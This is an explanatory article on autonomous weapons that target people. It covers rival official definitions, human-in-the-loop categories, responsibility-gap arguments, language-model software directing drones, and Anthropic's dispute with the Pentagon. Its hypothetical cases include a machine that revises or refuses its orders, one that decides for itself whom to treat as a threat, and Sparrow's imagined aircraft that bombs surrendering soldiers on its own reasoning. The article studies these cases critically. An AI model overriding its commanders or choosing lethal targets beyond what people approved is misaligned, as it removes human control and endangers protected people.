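# Autonomous weapons that target people: following orders, choosing targets, and the dispute over recognising humans

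## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean for one to target people?

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some, such as landmines, are old and crude, while others carry radar, cameras and machine-learning software. Apart from mines, those in service mostly strike objects such as incoming missiles, radars and ships. The sharpest disagreement is over autonomous weapons that strike people. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms.

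Those talks have no agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), and some governments prefer narrower ones. Many states share the understanding of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war. Its May 2021 position described autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches the weapon, sensor information that matches a generalised "target profile" triggers the strike.

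### From activation to strike

Activating an autonomous weapon can mean burying a mine, launching a drone or switching a ship's gun to automatic. The weapon's sensors then take readings from the surroundings. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal position paper first published in October 2025, lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals as things they can measure. A mechanism or a computer compares the reading with the target profile, a general description of what counts as a target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If the two match, the weapon strikes without anyone checking the reading first. None of this requires artificial intelligence, though AI widens the range of things a profile can describe.

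*Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, contrasts this process with ordinary gunnery. A gunner chooses where and when a shell will land, and doesn't have to give it a description of the target because it will land there whatever is there. Article 36 describes this as applying force to a "where and when", whereas the user of an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what" and leaves the sensors to determine the place and time, within some area and period.

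A landmine goes through the whole sequence with almost no technology. Article 36 gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes when a weight of more than 10 kilograms presses on it. That weight threshold is its target profile. The army that lays the mine intends it for enemy soldiers, but a farmer, a goat or a three-year-old child will also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile because fewer things press that hard, but a civilian tractor will still set it off.

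Every target profile leaves some mismatch between what the user wants to hit and what fits the profile. A crude profile includes unintended targets, while a very narrow one misses real targets whose sensor data do not fit closely enough. The mismatch also depends on the setting. A profile that matches the heat of any vehicle engine may do little civilian harm where only armoured columns drive, but a great deal where civilian cars share the road. Article 36 concludes that a commander needs to understand everything that fits the profile, including things nobody wants to attack.

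When activating the weapon, the user normally knows the area in which it will operate, how long it will stay active and the kind of target it will strike. The user does not know which individual person or object will set it off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

This ignorance matters less when the weapon operates under tight limits. If it runs for ten minutes over empty sea, the user can think through nearly everything that might happen. A mine, by contrast, may still be live years after the army that laid it has gone home. The ICRC holds that users must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it operates, and that they can do so only under strict limits.

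Guns that defend ships against missiles are the most familiar of the autonomous weapons that cause little controversy. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes one called Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun first installed on the USS Coral Sea in 1980. It can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate and track a threat, fire at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and check whether it has destroyed the target. The case for automation is strong because a crew has only seconds to respond to an anti-ship missile that has got past the outer defences. The weapon's target profile also suits missiles, since few harmless things fly at a warship the way a missile does. Article 36, which favours a ban on systems that target people, accepts that certain anti-missile systems have not caused excessive concern, even if there have been some problematic incidents.

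### The human in, on and out of the loop

Writers on military robots often sort them by how much a person is involved in each strike. *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early Human Rights Watch report calling for a ban, gave the three usual categories. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it selects targets and fires on its own, supervised by an operator who can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, it selects targets and fires without any human input or interaction.

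A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, because nobody has to approve the strike. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, also counts "operator-supervised" systems as autonomous weapons, and calls a weapon with a human in the loop "semi-autonomous".

How useful human supervision is depends on how much time and information the supervisor has. Human Rights Watch cites the robotics writer Peter W. Singer on C-RAM, a land-based relative of Phalanx that American forces first deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. Singer wrote that the operator had about half a second to overrule the system, and that few operators were willing to. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated system, even against evidence that it is wrong, automation bias. Human Rights Watch therefore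 also used the term "fully autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter.

One machine can also fall into different categories at different times. In 2010 South Korea installed sentry robots called SGR-1 for testing along its border with the North. Heat and motion sensors detected people in the demilitarised zone, and soldiers in a command centre then decided whether to fire the robot's machine gun or grenade launcher. According to Human Rights Watch, the robot could not fire without a human command, but an engineering institute's journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. In that mode it would be an autonomous weapon that targets people rather than a remote-controlled gun, though it would look the same from the outside.

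### What the term leaves out

A piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it can take off, navigate and return to base by itself. The ICRC's definition covers only autonomy in selecting a target and applying force to it. The crews of the American Predator and Reaper drones that flew over Afghanistan were often on the other side of the world, but a person identified the target and decided to fire.

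Drones that home in on a locked target are harder to classify, because software controls the last part of the flight. If an operator marks a truck on a screen and the drone then follows and hits it without further guidance, the operator still chose the target. The ICRC therefore leaves out of its definition weapons whose only autonomous function is locking on to a target defined beforehand, and the US Department of Defense classes them as semi-autonomous. The American directive also lets the operator choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not qualify. An operator who picks out six tanks on a road has selected the targets, whereas "any tank of this type in the valley" is a target profile.

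Some missiles are hard to classify under this distinction. A homing missile may lock on only after launch, when its seeker switches on near the target and picks up whatever is in view. The US Department of Defense still treats it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the selected targets will be in view at that moment. The crew is therefore relying on a prediction, and if other vehicles have driven into view since launch, the missile may strike something that nobody selected.

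Decision-support systems analyse data or propose targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* treats them as a separate application of military AI from autonomous weapons, with its own dangers, including human over-reliance on the output. The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the point at which a person makes the last decision, not on how carefully they make it. Someone who approves a long list of proposed targets with barely a glance may therefore exercise less judgement than an officer who activates a missile-defence gun after careful thought, even though only the gun counts as an autonomous weapon.

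### Striking people and striking objects

An anti-personnel autonomous weapon is one designed or used to strike people directly, while an anti-materiel one strikes objects. The distinction depends on what the weapon is aimed at, not on who dies. A weapon whose target profile describes a tank will probably kill the crew, and the current version of Phalanx can engage helicopters and small boats with people aboard, but both are anti-materiel because machines trigger them. Since the definition covers use as well as design, a weapon built for vehicles becomes anti-personnel if its users turn it on people.

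A weapon can target people without recognising them as human. An anti-personnel mine, for example, detects only pressure. Human-recognition targeting, in which sensors and software classify something as a person, a kind of person or a particular individual, is a much newer way to build an anti-personnel autonomous weapon.

In some cases, the law already treats weapons that target people differently from those that target objects. The 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines did not ban anti-vehicle mines. In a working paper for the CCW talks of August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended a similar distinction for autonomous weapons in general. It proposed prohibiting those designed or used to target humans directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", a term from the laws of war.

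### Some terms from the laws of war

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern how parties to an armed conflict may fight. They classify people by status and conduct. A *combatant* is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, except for medical and religious personnel, and the enemy may normally attack combatants whether or not they are fighting. Civilians are people who do not belong to the armed forces, and nobody may attack them. A civilian *taking a direct part in hostilities* loses that protection, but only while the participation lasts. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is participating directly if the motive is to help the enemy but not if it is private gain, though the two thefts might look identical to a camera.

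A person is *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight") if they have surrendered, been captured, or been left defenceless by wounds or sickness. Attacking such a person is unlawful, and a soldier can go from being a lawful target to a protected person within seconds.

*Distinction* is the rule that attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by their nature. A hotel is normally a civilian object, but it qualifies by its use while troops are staying in it.

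Even when the target is lawful, *proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on *precautions* requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm would be excessive.

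### How armed forces use autonomous weapons now

The ICRC says armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars, warships and similar objects, all of which are military objectives by nature. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armies have used them with far fewer constraints, and the ICRC calls the consequences for civilians unacceptable.

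This describes the typical case, and it comes from an organisation that wants a treaty and cites present practice as grounds for its proposed rules. It also depends on the broad definition. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, because it classed Phalanx and similar systems as "automatic". The ICRC counts those systems, and mines, as autonomous weapons, so its definition includes weapons already in use. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* called autonomous weapons "already a reality" and said that they were spreading fast, but added that the aim was not to ban all of them.

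The constraints that made older systems tolerable are loosening. The ICRC points to swarms, AI in targeting, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike and so extend autonomous targeting from defence to attack. Developers are also interested in letting armed drones that people now fly by remote control use force autonomously, and the ICRC reports interest in using autonomous weapons to target people directly.

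## When does a weapon follow an order, and when does it choose its own targets?

Critics of autonomous weapons often object that a machine chooses whom to kill, and defenders often reply that it only carries out its instructions. Both can be describing the same drone, because "choosing a target" covers three separate decisions. Someone or something has to pick the particular person to attack at a given place and time. Someone has to decide which class of people may be attacked, such as soldiers or anyone carrying a rifle. And someone has to set the aim of the attack, such as clearing a trench, and may later revise it.

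An order-following weapon may select the individual it strikes, but people have already fixed the class of target and the aim, and the weapon cannot change them. In volitional targeting, the system itself determines who should be attacked, either from a broad aim or from goals that it can revise. The term "volitional" is used in the debate about these weapons to mark a difference that some people think the law should recognise. No treaty defines it, and governments do not use it in their definitions of autonomous weapons.

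Piloted drones are already used both to target particular people and to target people who fit a description. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) contrasts these two American practices. In a "personality strike", the attackers know who the target is and are confident of where he is. In a "signature strike", they do not know his name and attack because his behaviour matches a pattern they associate with militancy. People make the decision in both cases, but the second kind is much easier to hand to software, because it already consists of comparing someone with a description.

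### One trench, four weapons

Suppose a commander wants to attack the enemy soldiers in a trench, marked on the map, during the next twenty minutes. The commander could use any of four imaginary weapons.

The operator of a *homing drone* watches the video, picks out one man and locks the drone on to him. The software then only steers the drone, which follows the man and strikes even if the radio link fails on the way.

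A *searching drone* carries a target profile that people fixed before launch, such as the outline and heat of a person holding a long gun. The commander sets the trench's boundaries and a time limit, and the drone flies along the trench and strikes whatever matches the profile. People chose the class of target and the aim, but not the individual, and the commander may never learn who he was. If a medic arrives during the search carrying a folded stretcher that looks enough like a rifle to match the profile, the drone will strike the medic.

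The commander gives the *trench guard* only an aim, to hold the trench for twenty minutes. The system determines what that requires and which people could prevent it. It may classify a man with a rifle as a threat, and perhaps also an unarmed man with a radio or several people gathering behind a nearby farmhouse, though the commander listed none of them. It may also reassess a man, so that he is a target in the third minute but not in the twelfth.

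The *free agent* gets the same order but can revise or refuse it. It might decide that the trench is not worth holding, or that the men in it should be allowed to retreat. Bellaby argues that a machine able to reflect on its orders could also disagree with them, which would make it too unpredictable to be of real use in war. The case is still worth considering, partly because some definitions of an autonomous weapon seem to describe a machine like this, and partly because general-purpose AI models already decline some instructions.

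An observer might not be able to tell these weapons apart, and an army can limit a capable machine to a simpler role. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself while an operator supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. That limit depends partly on procedure, which an army can change much faster than it can build a new drone.

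### How official definitions sort the four

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Its glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. The classification therefore depends on whether an operator or the weapon identifies the target, a low threshold that a weapon can meet without understanding anything. Under this definition, the homing drone is semi-autonomous and the searching drone is autonomous, with one complication.

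However, an operator may also select a "specific target group". Suppose a reconnaissance drone has found eight men in a trench, and the commander orders an attack on those eight. They might count as such a group, in which case a drone that struck only them would be semi-autonomous. But if the drone would also strike reinforcements who arrive later, its target is soldiers in general, which is not a specific group even if the attack is limited to the trench.

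The directive does not make clear how narrowly the operator must define the group. Just Security reads the repeated word "particular" in the directive's examples as a hint that "any hostile soldier" would be too broad, but finds no firm rule. It gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the directive does not settle whether the swarm may search the area for tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The trench case is harder still, because men scatter more easily than tanks, and once they have mixed with others it may be impossible to tell which eight the commander meant.

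Unlike the homing drone, a searching drone aimed at soldiers would need senior officials' approval before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel targets.

The 2023 directive replaced one from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two and found the same definition in both, except that the newer one drops the word "human" before "operator", which its glossary defines as a person anyway. The next revision may change more. On 5 June 2026 the president signed a memorandum ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version reduced human judgement over the use of force.

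The ICRC's definition classifies the four weapons the same way, excluding the homing drone and including the other three. Neither definition separates a weapon that applies a person's description of the target from one that forms its own. The ICRC addresses that difference indirectly, by proposing a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The trench guard would be a strong candidate for that ban. The ICRC would also ban the searching drone, for the simpler reason that it targets people.

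Britain used to set a far higher threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note, reserved the word for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* quotes the British definition as covering systems that have this ability and are also "capable of deciding a course of action without depending on human oversight and control". The searching drone's instruction, "strike whatever matches this profile inside these boundaries", does not express a higher-level intent the way "hold the trench" does. On the British definition, the drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if it kills a dozen men without anyone approving a single strike. The trench guard qualifies only if it really understands its order,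 and a government that wanted to field one could always claim that it calculates without understanding.

Article 36 called the definition far-fetched. Britain had promised not to develop lethal autonomous weapons, but Article 36 argued that the promise covered nothing engineers could build soon and left developers free to work on systems in which computers repeatedly make the targeting choices. The UK Ministry of Defence later replaced the 2011 note with *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, which it has since withdrawn in favour of a broader publication, *UK Air Power*.

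There is a case for setting a high threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. In ordinary speech, an autonomous person has aims and judgement, and a machine that fires when a reading passes a set value has neither. Bellaby draws a similar distinction, calling guns such as Phalanx automatic rather than autonomous because nothing in them evaluates whether to shoot. But the boundary is hard to draw. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022) finds that writers on the subject are far from clear about where automated behaviour ends and autonomous behaviour begins, and offers only the rule of thumb that autonomous systems respond more flexibly and are harder to predict.

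China's threshold is even higher. In a 2018 paper, quoted in the essay *China's position on autonomous weapons*, China proposed five essential features of a lethal autonomous weapon: lethality, autonomy throughout the task, no means of termination, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its capabilities. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses the same five features to describe only the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that a treaty might prohibit, and leaves the general definition open for further discussion. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society record of the talks, describes the five features as a package, so a weapon with only four of them would fall outside the proposed ban.

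Almost every weapon falls outside this definition. An ordinary landmine is lethal, acts without human control, usually cannot be called off and kills whoever steps on it, but it does not learn. The searching drone has a profile, a boundary and a time limit, so it does not kill "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets", as the fourth feature requires. The trench guard also discriminates, in its own way. Even the free agent might fall outside the definition, since a machine that weighs whether to obey takes conditions into account. Armies would have little use for a weapon that learned from its surroundings but killed without regard to them.

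The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" systems, which remain under human control and can be suspended at any time. A searching drone with a working radio link might fit that description. A drone that keeps flying after losing its link fits neither category, because nobody can suspend it but it lacks at least two of the five forbidden features.

| Weapon | What the machine settles | US Department of Defense, 2023 | ICRC | UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | China, "unacceptable" weapons, 2022 |
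|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing drone | The flight path | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Searching drone | The individual | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside |
| Trench guard | The individual and the class | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous if it understands the order | Outside, unless it has all five features |
| Free agent | The individual, the class and the aim | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Probably outside |

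China argues for a narrow ban because autonomy in some parts of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, and a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence. This concern is reasonable for missile-defence guns, but it is a weaker reason to exclude the searching drone, which is the simplest of the four weapons that kills people no human selected. A state could sign a ban that used the British or Chinese threshold and continue to buy searching drones.

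### Does the machine decide anything?

The best-known argument about weapons that choose their own targets comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does so for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow asked who could fairly be held responsible for the crime. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine would sometimes act unexpectedly, the commander ordered an attack but did not choose this target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. This problem is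 now usually called the responsibility gap.

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard replied that Sparrow's account of the machine is incoherent, because it excuses the commander by saying the machine makes genuine decisions, then excuses the machine by saying it is incapable of responsibility. Robillard thought that if the weapon is a real agent, it can bear responsibility for what it does. If it is not, the decisions belong to the programmers who wrote its rules and the commanders who deployed it, and the machine's apparent decisions are delayed effects of theirs.

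Wood (2026) argues that people can control an autonomous weapon without watching it, much as someone who sets a thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature even though the thermostat switches the heating on and off by itself. The weapon can extend its user's will in the same way. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do so, each vehicle it hits is one that the soldier wanted destroyed. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He says control over the policy is enough, provided the user knows the weapon's limits and has restricted its area, duration and targets accordingly. He adds that requiring direct control over each attack would rule out anti-missile systems that few people object to.

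This fits the searching drone well. The commander approved the profile, the trench and the twenty minutes, and a man in the trench with a rifle dies because the commander wanted men like him dead. The drone makes no judgement of its own about who deserves attack. Wood's argument also covers mistakes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing knows that civilians may be inside, and if they are, nobody says that he had no control over the grenade. However, Wood's worked examples are mostly about tanks. A commander's policy for people goes out of date faster than one for tanks, because a soldier may surrender within the twenty minutes.

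The trench guard's commander still set a policy, but it is only three words long, and the system decides the rest. Wood's second category, the "will-offloading" system, covers machines to which people hand over their judgement. His main example is decision-support software, because people tend to defer to its recommendations even when they formally approve every strike. The trench guard looks closer to that category than to the thermostat, because a commander who lets the machine decide who counts as a threat has handed over the judgement that Wood wants people to make before they launch.

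Robillard would presumably still say that the machine decided nothing. He may be right, but that does not mean a person decided to kill the man with the radio. The commander decided to hold a trench, the programmers decided how the software would weigh evidence of a threat, and none of them considered whether an unarmed man with a radio should die. With the searching drone, a general decision at least covers the individual, because anyone who reads the profile can see that it includes him. With the trench guard, perhaps nobody in the chain made any decision about people like the man with the radio. If machines decide nothing, it is therefore much easier to trace the drone's killings to a human decision than the trench guard's.

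The ICRC also holds that the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human". This is more a legal point than a philosophical one, because the laws of war address people, who must judge whether an attack is lawful and stay accountable for that judgement. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and each person or object the weapon then engages is a separate attack, although it acknowledges that others see the matter differently. If the searching drone strikes four men, the commander launched four attacks by switching it on and had to judge then whether all four were lawful. A commander could at least attempt that with a known profile and a trench under observation. With the trench guard, the commander has no way to carry out this duty, because the system has not yet determined which kinds of people it will attack.

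### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Bellaby accepts much of Robillard's account but still objects to the weapons. He distinguishes a machine that is *autonomous*, meaning that it acts without oversight but within a framework that people gave it, from one that has *autonomy* and can reflect on that framework and reject it. On this view, the searching drone and the trench guard are autonomous, but only the free agent would have autonomy. The people behind an autonomous machine therefore always remain responsible for what it does, however many layers of learned behaviour lie in between.

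Bellaby worries that they will unfairly have to accept blame, and perhaps punishment, for something they no longer control and could neither prevent nor reasonably predict. Sparrow worried instead that nobody would be responsible. Both objections are stronger when the weapon is less predictable, so they apply more to the trench guard than to the searching drone.

Leveringhaus thinks the responsibility gap is easier to close than either of them allows, and gives four replies. Sparrow's argument concerns blame for a past event, but an army can also assign responsibility in advance by making someone supervise the weapon. In some moral traditions, killing in war is permissible because of what the target has done, whether or not anyone can be held responsible for the killing. People who deploy an unpredictable weapon know it is unpredictable and choose to impose that risk on those nearby. States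 can pay compensation for harm their forces do, as the United States did after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians.

The reply about the target's conduct fails for Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, because they were no longer legitimate targets. Compensation matters to a bereaved family, but it does not establish who did wrong. The reply about knowingly imposing a risk is the strongest, and it works for both weapons. A commander who sends the searching drone into a trench that medics are known to use has taken a risk that is easy to identify. Activating the trench guard without knowing how it identifies threats makes a commander more reckless and does not reduce their responsibility. Still, being to blame for running a risk is not quite the same as being to blame for killing a particular man, and Leveringhaus does not show who bears the second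 kind of blame.

His replies also assume that someone deployed the weapon for a particular operation. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, considers unsupervised systems that a state puts in place during peacetime against armed groups it is not yet fighting. These systems have latitude over the aim itself, because engaging a target might start the hostilities. In traditional just war thinking, only a legitimate political authority may make that decision. Phillips is unpersuaded by some other objections to autonomous weapons, but finds it unclear how anyone could meet this requirement. The twenty-minute limit keeps the trench guard well short of that, but without the trench and the time limit, the order to "hold" would start to look like a standing permission to fight.

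### Criteria that nobody wrote

The searching drone described so far has a profile that a person could write down. Developers can also produce a profile by machine learning. They show software many images, some labelled "soldier", and an automatic process adjusts the software until its outputs match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it. If most of the soldiers in the images wore helmets, the software may have learned to look largely for helmets, and it may identify a journalist in a helmet as a soldier.

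When a weapon learns its target profile from images, people choose the word "soldier" and the images, but the training determines what the weapon counts as a soldier. With a landmine, users can work out what would set it off, such as anything that weighs more than ten kilograms. Users of a learned profile can only test it on examples and estimate how often it will go wrong, and the estimate holds only if the conditions where they use the weapon resemble those in the test.

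This does not by itself make the searching drone volitional. Once training has finished and the developers have frozen the software, the drone applies the same criteria in the twentieth minute as in the first. It cannot change them to put the man with the radio ahead of the man with the rifle. Wood accepts opaque components on these terms, and suggests that users can compensate by demanding a higher level of confidence before a strike, requiring matching results from several kinds of sensor, or loading lists of markings that the weapon must never attack. The ICRC is stricter, and compares using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain to blind firing. The US directive falls somewhere between them. It requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, but does not specify how good the explanation has to be. A commander can judge a classifier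 by its performance record without knowing how it works, much as soldiers use fuses whose chemistry few of them could explain, but only if that record exists and comes from places that really are similar.

The argument fails if the software keeps learning after launch. A drone that adjusted its criteria after every strike could end the twenty minutes attacking a class of people defined by criteria that nobody had approved or tested. Wood excludes such systems from his argument, and the ICRC considers them likely to be indiscriminate by nature. China lists this kind of learning among its five features, but would prohibit it only in combination with the other four.

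The choice of label for a learned profile also blurs the line, though less obviously. Developers could train the software on images marked "threat" instead of "soldier", then freeze it and load it into a searching drone. The drone would formally be an order-following weapon, with a fixed profile, a boundary and a time limit, but it would sort people much as the trench guard does, based on the labellers' judgements about danger. If it reports a match for "person with a rifle", someone looking at the same picture can check for the rifle, but there may be nothing in the picture to check if it reports a match for "threat".

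## What changes if a general-purpose AI model chooses the targets?

A drone with a frozen classifier can sort people only by the labels its developers trained into it, even if one of those labels is as vague as "threat". A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, doesn't need pre-trained labels. A commander could type "stop anyone who might attack the bridge", and the model would determine who that covers.

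An image classifier receives a picture and returns a score for each of its labels, perhaps 0.93 for "person with rifle", and the weapon strikes if the score passes a set value. It cannot take a goal as input. A language model receives text, and often images, and generates text that may be an answer, a plan or a command for another program. It can divide a goal into steps, carry out the first, read the result and then choose the next. Developers also train these models to refuse some requests, whereas a classifier can only return a low score.

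Freezing the software gives less assurance with a language model than with a classifier, because a frozen language model's criteria for choosing targets can still change during a mission. They depend on how the commander worded the order, what reports have arrived since, and what the model wrote earlier. Two officers who want the same thing but phrase it differently might launch weapons with different target profiles, and neither officer would have seen the profile their weapon used. A frozen model could serve as the trench guard, the imaginary weapon that is given only the aim of holding a trench.

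Testing gets harder for the same reason. Testers can count a classifier's mistakes on sample images, but they have no comparable way to sample the orders commanders might give and the situations in which a model might have to interpret them.

The flexibility could also protect people. A commander could tell the model in one sentence to spare anyone carrying a stretcher, without collecting new images or retraining the model. The model could take account of a surrender announced by radio, which no image would show. It can also write out its reasons before it acts, though these would help an investigator only if they actually determined its choice.

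### Language models that direct drones

In February 2026 the American start-up Scout AI (2026) released film of its Fury software running a ground vehicle and several drones on a mission in central California. A commander gave Fury an objective. Fury wrote a plan, submitted it to the commander for approval, then gave each machine its task in plain language. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and coordinated their next actions. The trade site NextGenDefense describes the mission as search-and-destroy, and the drones destroyed the target, according to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*.

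People set the objective, approved the plan and supervised. Scout AI describes the operator as "in the loop for supervision", but a person who supervises is normally described as *on* the loop. In its press release, the company mentions approval of the plan but no separate approval of the strike. How much the software chose therefore depends on whether the plan named a particular vehicle or only a type of vehicle. This account comes from Scout AI, which sells the software.

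Fury uses a vision-language-action model. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* explains that such a model takes in video of the robot's surroundings and a written instruction, and directly produces commands for the robot. Developers build one by further training a model that already handles images and language, using examples that pair instructions with camera footage and records of a robot's movements. Older autonomous systems mostly followed "if this, then that" scripts. New Atlas gives the example of a commander who says "find the red vehicle" and leaves Fury to work out how, perhaps by sending other drones ahead as scouts. It also says such software might make up a plan detached from reality and keep following it.

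The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wants something similar for whole fleets. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest in January with up to $100 million in awards. Entrants had to build software that lets a commander direct many different unmanned vehicles by speech, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose group helped to launch the contest, wanted commanders to use plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

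OpenAI joined the contest as a partner of two defence companies. According to people familiar with the arrangement cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Elon Musk's companies also entered, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which describes five phases, from software development to real-world tests. The contest was due to last six months. In November the department reported progress but had still not published the results, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

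Translating an order is a more limited job than choosing targets, but the two can overlap. If a commander says "hit the mortar team behind the wall", the software has to turn "the mortar team" into a position or a description that a drone can use. If it picks the wrong group of men, the software has chosen the target. Donovan wants orders to describe an effect rather than an action, and the more they do, the more the software has to fill in.

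The US Army wants to go beyond translation. An official told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Army's planned software for unmanned vehicles would turn human intent into mission plans, carry them out, and assign new tasks as the terrain and the enemy's situation required. This is a goal, and the Army may or may not use a language model to reach it. Scout AI's target was a vehicle. The Pentagon has presented its contest as a way to give tasks to fleets, without mentioning software that picks out people to attack.

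### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for that last step. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

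In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, so other companies that want the department's business face the same demand.

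Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February, reposted in full on an online forum as *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Jacobine, 2026). Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough to power them and would put American troops and civilians at risk, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but the department had not accepted.

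This is an objection to using such weapons now, and it leaves room for Anthropic to supply them later. One commenter under Jacobine's post, quinn, read it that way and worried that Anthropic's own employees had missed the point. Better accuracy alone would not satisfy Amodei, who added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today". Anthropic also told the department that dropping its limits would contradict its deeply held values. That sounds like a more permanent objection, but Anthropic was defending both restrictions together at the time.

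Anthropic's exclusion was also narrow because it covered only fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He praised the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and listed operational planning and intelligence analysis among the military tasks that Claude already performed. The terms would apparently have allowed a decision-support system in which Claude proposed people to attack and an officer approved each strike. They may also have allowed a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches, though the ICRC and the Pentagon both count that as autonomous.

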